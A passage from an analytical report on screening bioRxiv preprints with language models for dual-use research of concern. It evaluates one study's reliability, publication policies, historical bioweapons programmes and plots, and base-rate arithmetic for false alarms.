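To test whether the model gave high scores to irrelevant papers, the team added two control groups of 500 random papers each. One came from the bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected, and the other from arXiv, a server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science. The team also ran the 1,000 filtered papers through a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The averages below cover all 17 criteria.

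| Papers | Number | Average score, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random arXiv papers | 500 | 0.001 |
| Random bioRxiv papers that the filter rejected | 500 | 0.020 |
| Filtered bioRxiv papers, scored by gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Filtered bioRxiv papers, scored by GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 1.162 |

Papers on unrelated subjects scored almost nothing, so the pipeline can recognise the subject matter. A harder test would have used papers that specialists considered harmless but that covered the same dangerous pathogens, because a reviewer would have to tell those apart from the worrying ones. The team also compared all the groups with scores drawn at random, which would average 2.5, but software that gave every paper a zero would differ from random scoring too.

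The controls provide weaker evidence about what the keyword filter missed. Their average score of 0.020 across 500 papers and 17 criteria amounts to about 170 points in total, and a flag requires only three. The average could therefore be this low even if some papers deserved a flag. Even if none of the 500 did, the sample could not rule out a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or some 300 of the roughly 50,000 papers the filter discarded.

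### Agreement between runs

Because the model scored each paper three times, the team could measure how far it agreed with itself. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of one means the runs always agreed, and zero means they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

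For GPT-4.1, the 17 alpha values ranged from 0.332 to 0.797, so no criterion quite met the standard for reliable conclusions. Eight met the exploratory standard, though one did so only with rounding, at 0.668. The two lowest values, 0.332 and 0.395, were for the governance criteria a security reviewer would care about most, which cover practical detail on obtaining an agent or turning it into a weapon. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low values to both the model's inconsistency and the vagueness of their own categories, and they call for experts to check the governance scores before anyone bases policy on them. Rarity may also have lowered the values, since alpha tends to fall when nearly every paper scores zero.

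The reporting contains some errors that matter to anyone reusing the figures. The fourth DURC criterion is about the range of species a pathogen can infect in the definitions and the chart of scores, but it is labelled "enhanced transmissibility" in the table of agreement values. Weaponisation is the eighth criterion in the definitions and the ninth in that table, so it is unclear whether its agreement was 0.531 or 0.668. The table also lists gpt-oss-120b as having ten criteria at or above 0.67, but only five of the listed values are that high. These errors don't change the number of flags, but they make it unclear which flags are more consistent.

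### Flags without a right answer

Agreement between runs measures consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. To find out how often the flags were right, the team would have needed specialists to label a set of papers independently. The team had no such labels at any scale, so nobody knows the system's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) or its precision (the share of its flags that are real cases).

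Labels would first require agreement on what counts as a real case. Suppose that two specialists read all 232 flagged papers. One accepts the 150 that she thinks deserved a closer look, which gives a precision of 65 per cent. The other accepts a flag only if she would have asked the authors to remove something, and finds two such papers, a precision of less than 1 per cent. Judging by the record of ASM's journals, the stricter standard might leave no correct flags.

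GPT-4.1's average on the filtered papers was about six times gpt-oss-120b's. GPT-4.1 may have rated the papers too high, or gpt-oss-120b too low, and without expert labels neither model's scores can be used to check the other's. The difference also makes the controls harder to interpret, because the team gives a single average for each control group without stating which model produced it. If it was gpt-oss-120b, the rejected papers' average of 0.020 should be compared with that model's 0.19 on the filtered papers, and the gap is much smaller than the table first suggests.

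Volunteer scientists had also already considered whether posting each flagged preprint could harm the public. Sharma and colleagues think that bioRxiv favours speed over careful risk assessment, and that software can find material that hurried people overlook. The volunteers may equally have noticed this material and decided that it was fine to post, as ASM's editors always have. Asking the volunteers would be one way to find out, but the study did not compare its flags with any human decisions.

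The team does not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were careless. Its own example is a paper that it says pursued a legitimate public-health goal. The team flagged papers without considering anyone's intent, the skill and equipment needed to turn an abstract into a weapon, or the regulations that make this harder. Sharma and colleagues are concerned that preprints contain technical detail, that language models can explain it to people with little training, and that commercial laboratory services could then let those people act on it. They tested only whether preprints contain such detail.

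### What a newer model would change

OpenAI has released several generations of stronger models since GPT-4.1 came out in 2025. A current model would probably score papers more consistently. It could also read whole papers, including the methods sections that the study left out, and papers in other languages, without a keyword filter selecting them first. The research team plans most of these extensions.

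Tests on other subjects give some reason for optimism about how well AI can read papers. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026), researchers tested 11 recent models on three topics in materials science, first on titles and abstracts and then on full texts. They concluded that the models made screening faster and could handle large, mixed collections of papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which models sorted abstracts with up to 90 per cent overall accuracy, and discusses using them as a first filter for preprints. But overall accuracy can be misleading when few papers matter. If one paper in a hundred were a real case, software that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate.

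These tests were about relevance. Most materials scientists would agree on whether a paper concerns a given alloy, so a researcher can mark the model against that answer. There is no such agreement on whether a virology paper is too risky to post. The NSABB's members were specialists who could discuss the H5N1 manuscripts with one another, and they still gave opposite advice within a few months. A stronger model might reproduce one panel's judgement very well, but a different panel would still disagree with it.

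The study's categories also come largely from the 2024 US policy, which no longer applies, so a rerun would need new ones.

A better reader also cannot supply facts that the authors left out, such as what their biosafety committee asked them to change or what they chose not to publish.

### Declarations, restricted methods and earlier review

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare DURC-relevant content by ticking a box, and that journals keep abstracts open while giving only verified researchers the detailed methods. They don't want to block papers. Applicants for grants in high-consequence research would add a short self-assessment, and institutional biosafety committees would use screening software to decide which proposals their experts should read first. None of this needs a new law or treaty, which is an advantage given the Geneva talks.

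Declarations take the least effort of these, and they rely on the judgement of the people who know the work best. *Science* and PNAS already ask authors to identify their own papers as possible DURC, according to *Science Editor*. Smith and Sandbrink favour a stricter rule, under which a server would refuse any paper whose authors did not declare it free of dual-use potential. They think a common policy is feasible because there are only a few large servers. Authors who don't know the categories could use a tool such as the *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a Dutch online questionnaire that helps researchers assess their own projects.

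But a declaration is reliable only if the author is aware of dual-use risks and candid about them, and the editor who had never heard of dual use was probably not alone. In a trial between 2017 and 2019, several journals had authors describe their DURC oversight in a free-text box. Sharma and colleagues criticise the format because it did not capture how authors had assessed the risks and left the whole burden on them. Authors who expect a declaration to delay their paper also have a reason to decide that it doesn't apply. And if the server displays the answers, every reader can see which papers are the most sensitive.

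Restricting only the methods would deal with misuse more directly, because it would leave the findings open but control what someone would need to copy the work. Medical researchers already do something similar with patient data. The managers of a British database of general-practice records, for instance, check applicants and their study plans before granting access. Smith and Sandbrink point out that journals could still give peer reviewers access to the methods, and that scientists would still get credit for what they deposited.

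Gatekeeping would mostly burden honest scientists. Researchers have complained that the US genetic database which Sharma and colleagues use as their model is needlessly hard to use. If the gatekeepers judge applicants by their institution's reputation, a competent virologist at a little-known university will wait longer than a mediocre one at a famous university. Smith and Sandbrink also warn that authors with poorly documented or invented data could cite security as an excuse not to share them. Someone would have to pay for the gatekeeping and decide which papers needed it, and the study's flags are not yet reliable enough to base that decision on.

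An advantage of reviewing manuscripts before publication, as ASM and the preprint servers do, is that a person reads each one and can write to its authors. The reviewer can suggest removing a detail, as happened with the botulinum papers, or consult a specialist. The publisher Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, also lets editors commission a peer review solely to assess the risk of misuse.

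By then, though, the experiment is finished, and the results may already have gone to co-authors, funders and conference audiences. A refusal also binds only the journal or server that makes it. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that when one server flags a paper, the others should agree not to post it until specialists have reviewed it. An online post, *biosecurity dual use screening project proposal*, quotes Sever as saying that dual-use screening of preprints is desirable and "already happens to an extent", and that the main servers talk to one another regularly. However, a shared flag would make mistakes more harmful, because an author misjudged by one volunteer could be shut out of every large server, with only a slow journal review as a remedy.

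Smith and Sandbrink would prefer the review to happen earlier, while it can still change the experiment. One model is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. An editor could add a biosecurity specialist to the reviewers of a risky plan. The format suits studies that test a stated hypothesis, but the worrying research is more often exploratory, with methods that change along the way.

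Where biosafety committees exist, they see the full proposal and could already do this. Software that ranked proposals by priority would also do less damage when it was wrong, since a false alarm would take an hour of an expert's time rather than lead a stranger to accuse someone in public. But a tired committee may approve whatever the software ranks low with little scrutiny, even though the software cannot inspect the laboratory and might misinterpret the plan. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on published abstracts, which are shorter and more polished than draft proposals, so its performance on proposals is still unknown. The approach would also not help the many places without formal review. Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with a formal framework for overseeing DURC.

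## What past weapons programmes and plots left in public view

Scientists who submit a paper to a journal or preprint server expect it to be read. Advocates of wider monitoring also hope to find people who hide their work, such as a government with a secret weapons programme or someone planning an attack. This can work only if those people leave traces in public, the traces appear early enough for someone to intervene, a human or automated reader can tell them from the traces of ordinary science, and someone with the authority to act believes the reader and acts on the warning.

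Past cases offer a rough test of automated monitoring. The people who investigated them had no language models, so they may have missed evidence that was in print. The more useful questions are what a better reader could have found and whether finding it would have changed what happened.

### The silence Flerov noticed

In a famous case from 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he concluded, correctly, that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their research had become secret.

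Flerov was unusually well placed to notice the gap in publications. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause, so he knew what other laboratories ought to have been following up. The field was small, and its members had published eagerly in 1939. A secret project made a sudden gap much more likely, so the gap was evidence of one. It was not proof, because many physicists had left their laboratories for radar and other war work, which would have thinned out the journals even if nobody had been building a bomb.

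His warning had little visible effect at first. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* recounts that he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former chief, enclosing pages of calculations, and got no reply. He then wrote to Stalin, who may never have seen the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first Soviet intelligence reports of the British and American effort to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the decision to pressure from Soviet scientists as well as to the spies' reports. Flerov's inference was correct and probably helped, but Soviet spies had already reported the effort.

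Flerov's inference would be much harder to repeat in biology, because he was watching one narrow topic and a few dozen laboratories. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, counted some 17,000 institutions that published on biology in 2022 alone. Every week, researchers at those institutions stop publishing on a subject because they retire, lose a grant, join a company or change interests. Software of the kind that scored bioRxiv preprints cannot detect missing papers. To notice a gap, it would have to predict what each scientist should be publishing, which would mean keeping a record of each scientist.

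### Iraq's papers and Iraq's purchases

Iraq is the only country whose biological weapons programme international inspectors have uncovered against its will. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Iraq denied having a biological programme until July 1995, as the former inspector Richard Spertzel (2002) told a US Senate subcommittee in *U.S. Policy in Iraq*.

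According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq maintained that ten people had done a little defensive research between 1985 and 1990 and had produced only ten basic research papers. The short list of papers supported this cover story by making the programme look minor. Amy Smithson, who interviewed dozens of the inspectors, estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that about 500 people worked on Iraq's biological weapons.

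It is doubtful that the inspectors learned anything from what Iraqi scientists published. Suresh (2024), in a project for an online course, wrote that they looked for sudden changes of subject and unexplained gaps in output. The inspectors' own accounts don't support this claim, which would otherwise be an excellent precedent for monitoring. In *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an article written soon after he left the commission's staff, Terence Taylor credits site visits and purchase records and does not mention publications.

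Iraq's programme left other public traces. Smithson notes that two of its members attended a British conference on anthrax in August 1988, hoping to meet scientists from Britain's biodefence institute, and that the head of its research team had a British doctorate in microbiology. These facts might have interested an observer who already suspected Iraq, but they would have looked like ordinary scientific activity to anyone else.

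The inspectors began with what Taylor called "virtually a blank sheet of paper". They went to nearly eighty sites, including drug factories, university laboratories, breweries and dairies, and after several years had found very little hard evidence. In autumn 1994 they compared the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired with what it could account for. Growth media are the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes, and hospitals everywhere use them in small amounts. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, the comparison strengthened the inspectors' suspicion of a plant called Al Hakam.

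In December 1994 the inspectors asked a few governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq ten tons of growth media in the 1980s, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation by JTA, a Jewish news agency. By the following February, UN officials were telling reporters about 33 tons and calling Iraq's explanations "lame", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. The inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack later gave the total as 42 tonnes, in the paper introduced by The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Her team found 22 tonnes still unused. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20 for diagnosis, but the inspectors rejected this because neither the types nor the amounts suited Iraqi hospitals.

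A purchase of growth media is weak evidence of the buyer's purpose. The inspectors got strong evidence by comparing the amount bought with the amount that hospitals could plausibly use, then going to the warehouses to see what was left. Purchase records had helped them before. In April 1994, according to CBW Events, a handwritten list of letters of credit for imports was considered a "major breakthrough" on Iraq's chemical weapons.

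By March 1995 the evidence had convinced at least two Security Council members who had been pressing to lift sanctions. Iraq admitted in July that it had made biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons until after General Hussein Kamal, who had run the programme, fled to Jordan in August. Taylor was struck by how much the inspectors had missed until then. Smithson gives them more credit because they had forced the first admission before anyone defected.

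The purchases fit the assumption about timing. Iraq bought most of the growth media in 1988 and filled its bombs and warheads around the turn of 1991, so anyone who had connected the sales at once would have had two years' warning. But the records were in the files of a company, an Iraqi ministry and an intelligence service, so the volunteers Jeremias and Himmel imagined, working from public information, could not have read them.

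Iraq's programme also shows the risk of false alarms. Smithson judges what outsiders knew by the sites that the US-led coalition bombed in 1991. The coalition hit two of the programme's sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji, but missed Al Hakam, the main production plant, and a vaccine factory that had switched to making a toxin. It also destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with weapons, and analysts had wrongly listed two other sites as production plants.

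American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1990. In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that it was active again and larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. Their claim that it had mobile laboratories relied on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such laboratories and no active programme.

### The Soviet programme and its defectors

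The Soviet programme was large but not easy to find. Smithson estimates that it had about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. The modern programme began with a secret decree in 1971, and the Soviet Union continued it after helping to found the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

American analysts had suspected since at least 1965 that the Soviet army tested biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea, but they held back from saying so because what they could see in aerial photographs looked too small and ill-defined. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Four Soviet informants described the aftermath to American intelligence, the most important of them a physician who had compared notes with other doctors. Washington raised the matter publicly in 1982. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, although their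 own published anthrax figures were hard to reconcile with that explanation. The outbreak was the programme's clearest trace in public view, and it appeared only after people had died. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

In the 1980s, American analysts also tried something close to what advocates of monitoring now propose. They reviewed Soviet scientific literature alongside satellite images, intercepted communications and informants' reports. According to Smithson, the literature reviews suggested that further ministries might be involved and led to a consensus that the Soviet Union was trying to engineer new kinds of biological weapon. Later testimony confirmed their main conclusion. But Doug MacEachin, then the CIA's chief of arms control, recalled that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence too often. The officials who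 should have used the correct inference therefore had no good reason to trust it over the worse ones that came with it.

More careful reading might not have settled the matter, because many of the scientists didn't know what they were working on. Recruits usually took what looked like ordinary research posts. Those who advanced were first told that the work was for defence against an American programme, and learned only at a later stage that it was for attack. A young scientist who wrote that a project would help to understand a disease might have been sincere.

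Certainty about the Soviet programme came from defectors, site visits and an official admission. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described it. His account overturned the belief in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. British and American experts then visited seven Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994, where they saw test chambers and reinforced buildings that didn't match the explanations they heard. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Ken Alibek, its former deputy director on the civilian side, defected to the United States.

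Even then, governments acted slowly. One scientist who debriefed Alibek dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy", and officials took it seriously only after a veteran of the old American programme joined the sessions. Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist, said that US intelligence waited eight years after his arrival to question him. Smithson also faults Britain and the United States for not pressing Moscow hard enough to close the programme after their visits. Governments that hesitated over first-hand testimony from senior insiders would probably hesitate longer over a software-generated score for an abstract.

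Both men went on reading what their former colleagues published. Alibek took certain Russian papers on engineered microbes as a sign that weapons research was continuing. Popov drew the same conclusion because his old colleagues now published only a few "lousy, lousy papers", which suggested to him that the real work was secret again. Either may be right, and the United States still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme. But if publishing and not publishing both count as evidence against a laboratory, its publication record can never clear it.

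Insiders such as Alibek and Popov also know things that are never published. Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, wrote in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research centre, that AI could quickly search scientific papers, patents and procurement records for signs of illicit work. She thought it poorly suited to judging intent or the unwritten, hands-on skill that mattered in past weapons programmes. The Soviet case fits her view fairly well. The literature could show which subjects interested Soviet scientists, but it took a defector to reveal what the state wanted the research for.

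### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Groups and individuals have smaller operations to hide than states do, and they publish no official scientific literature. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that recruited science graduates, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. The material it released in and around Tokyo caused no known deaths. Its members later used nerve gas to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995.

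Much about Aum was public. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that Armageddon was coming and spoke about poison gas in sermons that the movement circulated. In 1989 a lawyer campaigning against the group vanished with his wife and baby son, and his colleagues suspected Aum from the beginning. In the summer of 1993 people living near its building in eastern Tokyo complained about a terrible smell. Local officials investigated, but nobody connected the smell with an attempted attack until years later. On New Year's Day 1995 a national newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that police had found traces of a nerve-gas by-product near Aum's main compound.

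Software scanning Aum's sermons would surely have flagged them. The police would have learned that a group they already distrusted talked about apocalypse and gas, but almost nothing about biology. They lacked the confidence to act against a legally recognised religious organisation more than they lacked hints, and they did not search Aum's premises until two days after the subway attack.

There was far less to read in the anthrax case. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. A doctor at a Florida hospital raised the alarm after recognising the disease in a newspaper photo editor.

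The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence institute, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial, and some scientists still doubt the department's conclusion. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

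Even if the Justice Department was right about Ivins, a search of public text would have produced only a list of anthrax specialists, which the FBI could compile without software. Ivins had published for years on anthrax vaccines because that was his job, and any search by subject would have flagged his papers along with those of every colleague in the field. The disturbing material that investigators later cited was in private emails about his mental state and in what he told people treating him. Earlier in the same investigation, they had suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government eventually cleared him and paid him a settlement worth millions of dollars.

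### What attackers tell other people

People who mean to attack often reveal their intention, on purpose or not, which psychologists who study targeted violence call leakage. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone or nearly alone. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew the person was committed to an extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody knew specifics of the preparations.

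Other samples give similar results. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, examined 120 European cases and concluded that lone actors often announce their intent and are more visible than many assume. Gill (2019) reported in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* that in 86.5 per cent of cases, others knew of the person's grievances, extreme ideology and desire to hurt people.

But those who knew were often relatives, friends and acquaintances, and software that reads open posts cannot detect private conversations with them. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, examined this distinction using court records on 31 people in the United States who had acted, or planned to act, in the name of the Islamic State group without taking orders from it. Twenty-six had disclosed something beforehand. The table converts the study's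 percentages into numbers of people.

| What the person disclosed | People, out of 31 | Of these, people who did so online |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the group or for earlier attacks | 23 | 18 |
| Intent to commit violence | 25 | 11 |
| Details of a plan | 20 | 7 |

"Online" in the table includes private messages. People expressed support mostly in writing and to the general public. They mentioned intentions and plans mostly in speech and to people they took for fellow sympathisers, some of whom were working for the FBI. Software that read only public posts would therefore have found many declarations of support, which large numbers of people make without hurting anyone, but relatively few of intent.

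Public posts did help in some cases. One man declared his support for the Islamic State on Facebook before he began meeting an FBI source, to whom he later described his plans. His post gave investigators a reason to look at him before the conversations produced evidence of a plot. Of the 26 people who disclosed something, 22 had been in contact with an undercover agent or source. That contact may have produced some of the disclosures, though 18 of the 22 had also talked to somebody else.

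Rose and Morrison found that two of the 26 people who had disclosed something went on to begin an attack, compared with three of the five who had disclosed nothing. With so few people the difference could easily shift, but it suggests that disclosures give the police a chance to intervene. The police can use that chance only if someone reports what they heard, and witnesses sometimes assume that somebody else will. Rose and Morrison advise counterterrorism agencies not to rely on the internet as their main tool.

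None of this research covers biological attacks. Rose and Morrison counted shootings, bombings, stabbings and vehicle attacks. An attacker who needs months of laboratory work might have more time to reveal their plans, or might be a different sort of person from the young men in the court files, but there have been too few biological attackers to tell.

### Arrests that began online

Online activity has led police to catch several people seeking a poison. In the best-documented cases, the first lead was a purchase or a private conversation with an undercover officer.

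The clearest example of purchases revealing a plot is from Cologne, where in June 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man who had been making ricin, a plant poison. Intelligence services had noticed his online orders. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020. As in Iraq, the lead came from commercial data, but the authorities had to act on it within weeks rather than years.

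Undercover contact led to two convictions in 2015. Men in Liverpool and New York had each tried to buy ricin on hidden online markets, and each seller was an FBI agent. The Liverpool man told the jury that he had only been curious, and his defence shows how little even an attempted purchase reveals about purpose. The jury still convicted him, because trying to obtain the poison was itself a crime. In January 2023 German police arrested two Iranian brothers in Castrop-Rauxel after American authorities passed on a tip about messages on the messaging service Telegram. Searches found no poison, but a court later convicted one brother over the plan he had discussed.

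The published accounts of these cases support watching sales and infiltrating criminal markets, but offer little support for reading forums where people discuss biology. Police rarely explain everything that prompted an investigation, however, so public discussion may well have drawn their attention to some of these people before the first recorded lead.

In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in northern England. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on extreme beliefs, reports that he had a history of violence and alarming behaviour online, and that people had referred him three times to government programmes that try to steer people away from extremism. Police found ricin when they searched his home after the attack. A flag from a monitoring system would have been one more warning about somebody the authorities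 had already assessed and let go.

### The cases nobody knows about

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody discovered. If four of ten secret weapons programmes left traces and were discovered because of them, while the other six left none and stayed hidden, every known programme would have left traces, although only 40 per cent of all the programmes did. The same distortion affects timing, because the traces in known cases appeared early enough, or at least clearly enough, for someone to find them eventually.

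For attackers the distortion is smaller. An attack that makes people ill is usually noticed, and investigators then examine the culprit's past whether or not there was any warning. The anthrax letters are on record for this reason. But an attempt that makes no one ill may go unnoticed, as Aum's did for years, and so may an abandoned plan.

False alarms are even harder to count. Hatfill's case is on record because he sued the government, and the baby-milk factory's because it was bombed. Most researchers whom an analyst wondered about and then ruled out will never hear of it, so we can't tell from history how often ordinary science has looked like weapons work.

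Secrecy may also hide successes, because an intelligence service that stopped a plot after reading a public post might keep quiet to protect its methods. The published record would then make monitoring look less useful than it is. Outsiders cannot tell how often this has happened.

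## False alarms when real cases are rare

A short calculation can show how many harmless texts a monitoring system would flag for each dangerous one, which past cases can't. It uses the system's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its specificity (the share of harmless texts it leaves unflagged) and the base rate (the share of all texts that are real cases). Together these determine precision, the share of flagged texts that are real cases.

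### Bayes' rule and a million texts

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, combines the three numbers:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the number of real cases the system flags, and the bottom line is the total number of texts it flags. Suppose a system reads a million texts, ten of which are real cases. It catches 90 per cent of the real cases and ignores 99 per cent of the harmless texts. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for biological monitoring.

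The system flags nine of the ten real cases. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,990 harmless texts, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. Someone told only that the software was "99 per cent accurate" might expect nearly every flag to be real.

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because a system that caught all ten cases would still produce 10,000 false flags. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent cuts the false flags to about 1,000, so that one flag in 112 is real. For half the flags to be real, the system could wrongly flag only nine harmless texts in the million, a specificity of about 99.999 per cent.

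If a specialist takes 15 minutes over each flag, the 99 per cent system creates about 2,500 hours of work, or a year and a half for one full-time person. The 99.9 per cent system creates about 250 hours, a little over six weeks. If the million texts were a single month's posts, the 99 per cent system would need about 18 full-time reviewers to keep up. Fifteen minutes is enough only for easy cases, such as an obvious joke or a routine vaccine paper. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand flags in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

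It would be hard to test whether a system reached even these figures, because there are few known cases in biology. If it caught nine of ten known cases in a trial, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

The base rate matters as much as the software. The table shows the precision at three invented base rates, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent.

| Share of texts that are real cases | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
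|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |

Narrowing what the system reads can therefore help more than improving the model. Grant proposals for experiments on dangerous pathogens are far more likely to deserve a second look than posts on a general discussion forum.

### Second checks that repeat the first one's mistakes

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a second checker, with the same error rates as the first, examines every flag from the 99 per cent system. It would wrongly confirm about 100 of the 10,000 false flags and keep eight of the nine real ones, raising precision from one in 1,100 to about one in 13.

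But two readers of the same text seldom make independent mistakes. If one model flags an abstract about how a flu virus infects new species, the next probably will too, because both are given the same words and neither has information about the laboratory's safety arrangements. Suppose half the false flags come from texts that any model would misread in this way. About 5,000 of them would remain after the second check, and precision would be one in 560 at best.

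Sharma and colleagues averaged three runs for each preprint, but this has the same weakness, because a model that consistently scores vaccine papers too high will do so in all three runs. Their second model did not add a check either, because a paper could be flagged without high scores from both models.

A second check helps most when it uses different information from the first. UN inspectors in Iraq learned more by comparing purchases of growth media with hospitals' needs than they could have by rereading Iraq's declarations. Similarly, a biosafety officer who phones a laboratory can learn things that a model couldn't get from an abstract.

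### What the preprint flags imply

If GPT-4.1's flag rate held across all the filtered preprints, the model would flag about 550 of them, or roughly 1 per cent of the study's 52,713 papers. If almost none of the flagged papers were dangerous, the system's specificity would be about 99 per cent, as in the invented example.

The estimate of 550 is weak, mainly because the team scored the 1,000 most recent papers instead of a random sample. The subjects that virologists write about change over time, so the rate of flags among older papers might be higher or lower. The total for the papers that passed the filter could be anywhere from 232, if none of the other 1,361 were flagged, to 1,593, if all of them were. The estimate also leaves out any flags among the roughly 50,000 papers that the filter discarded. It depends on the model too, since gpt-oss-120b scored the same papers much lower and would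 probably have flagged far fewer.

The precision of flags depends on what the operator is looking for as well as on the number of flags, so even an exact count would not be enough to calculate it. A preprint server looking for papers to discuss with their authors will find many more real cases than a police force looking for a plot, even if both use the same software on the same papers.

### The case against mining data for terrorists

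American officials and their critics had a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several agencies were planning or running programmes that searched large databases for signs of terrorism, and government auditors had counted 14 such programmes by 2004. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) opposed searching everyone's records for patterns that might predict who would become a terrorist, but did not object to investigators starting from a known suspect and tracing that person's connections. Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

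They objected partly because there were too few examples to learn from. Banks can build fraud-detection software from many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks come every few years and each differs from the last. They also cited a calculation by the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen. If a system with 99 per cent accuracy had searched nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers, it would have flagged about three million people. Checking them would have taken time investigators needed for genuine leads.

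Jonas and Harper also described a search that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, ran soon after the attacks. He looked for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 people on it, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked.

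They understated the list's value a little, because five hijackers among 1,200 people is tens of thousands of times the rate in the population. But Asher made the list by searching for certain Muslims, and it missed 14 of the 19 hijackers and would have put nearly 1,200 other people under suspicion.

Jonas and Harper thought the authorities should have paid more attention to people they already knew about. Surveillance in January 2000 had placed two of the future hijackers at a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia. One of them later appeared in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. When the FBI began to look for the other in late August 2001, it classed the search as routine and assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

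A National Research Council committee came to a similar view two years later. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" for developers. The committee still thought that data analysis could do a great deal to prevent attacks, but it found little evidence that anyone was effectively evaluating existing programmes. It wanted agencies to test each programme before use and periodically afterwards, and to compensate or otherwise help people whom a programme had wrongly harmed.

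The National Research Council committee also warned about linking records from different sources. If software wrongly links the records of two different people, it adds a cluster of someone else's information to an innocent person's file. A system that tried to match a forum user to a published scientist would run the same risk.

Large language models have weakened part of this argument, because they can recognise examples of a threat without training on thousands of past ones. But measuring how well they do so still takes real cases, and using them does not change the base rate. Biological attacks are much rarer than the terrorist attacks that Jonas and Harper already thought too rare for predictive modelling.

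### What government screening has found

Some of the few measured results come from US immigration control. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, members of Congress pressed the Department of Homeland Security to check applicants' social media. A memo to the department's secretary, *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion* (Taylor and Rodríguez, 2016), called wider screening "an immediate operational imperative". The immigration agency had already begun trials.

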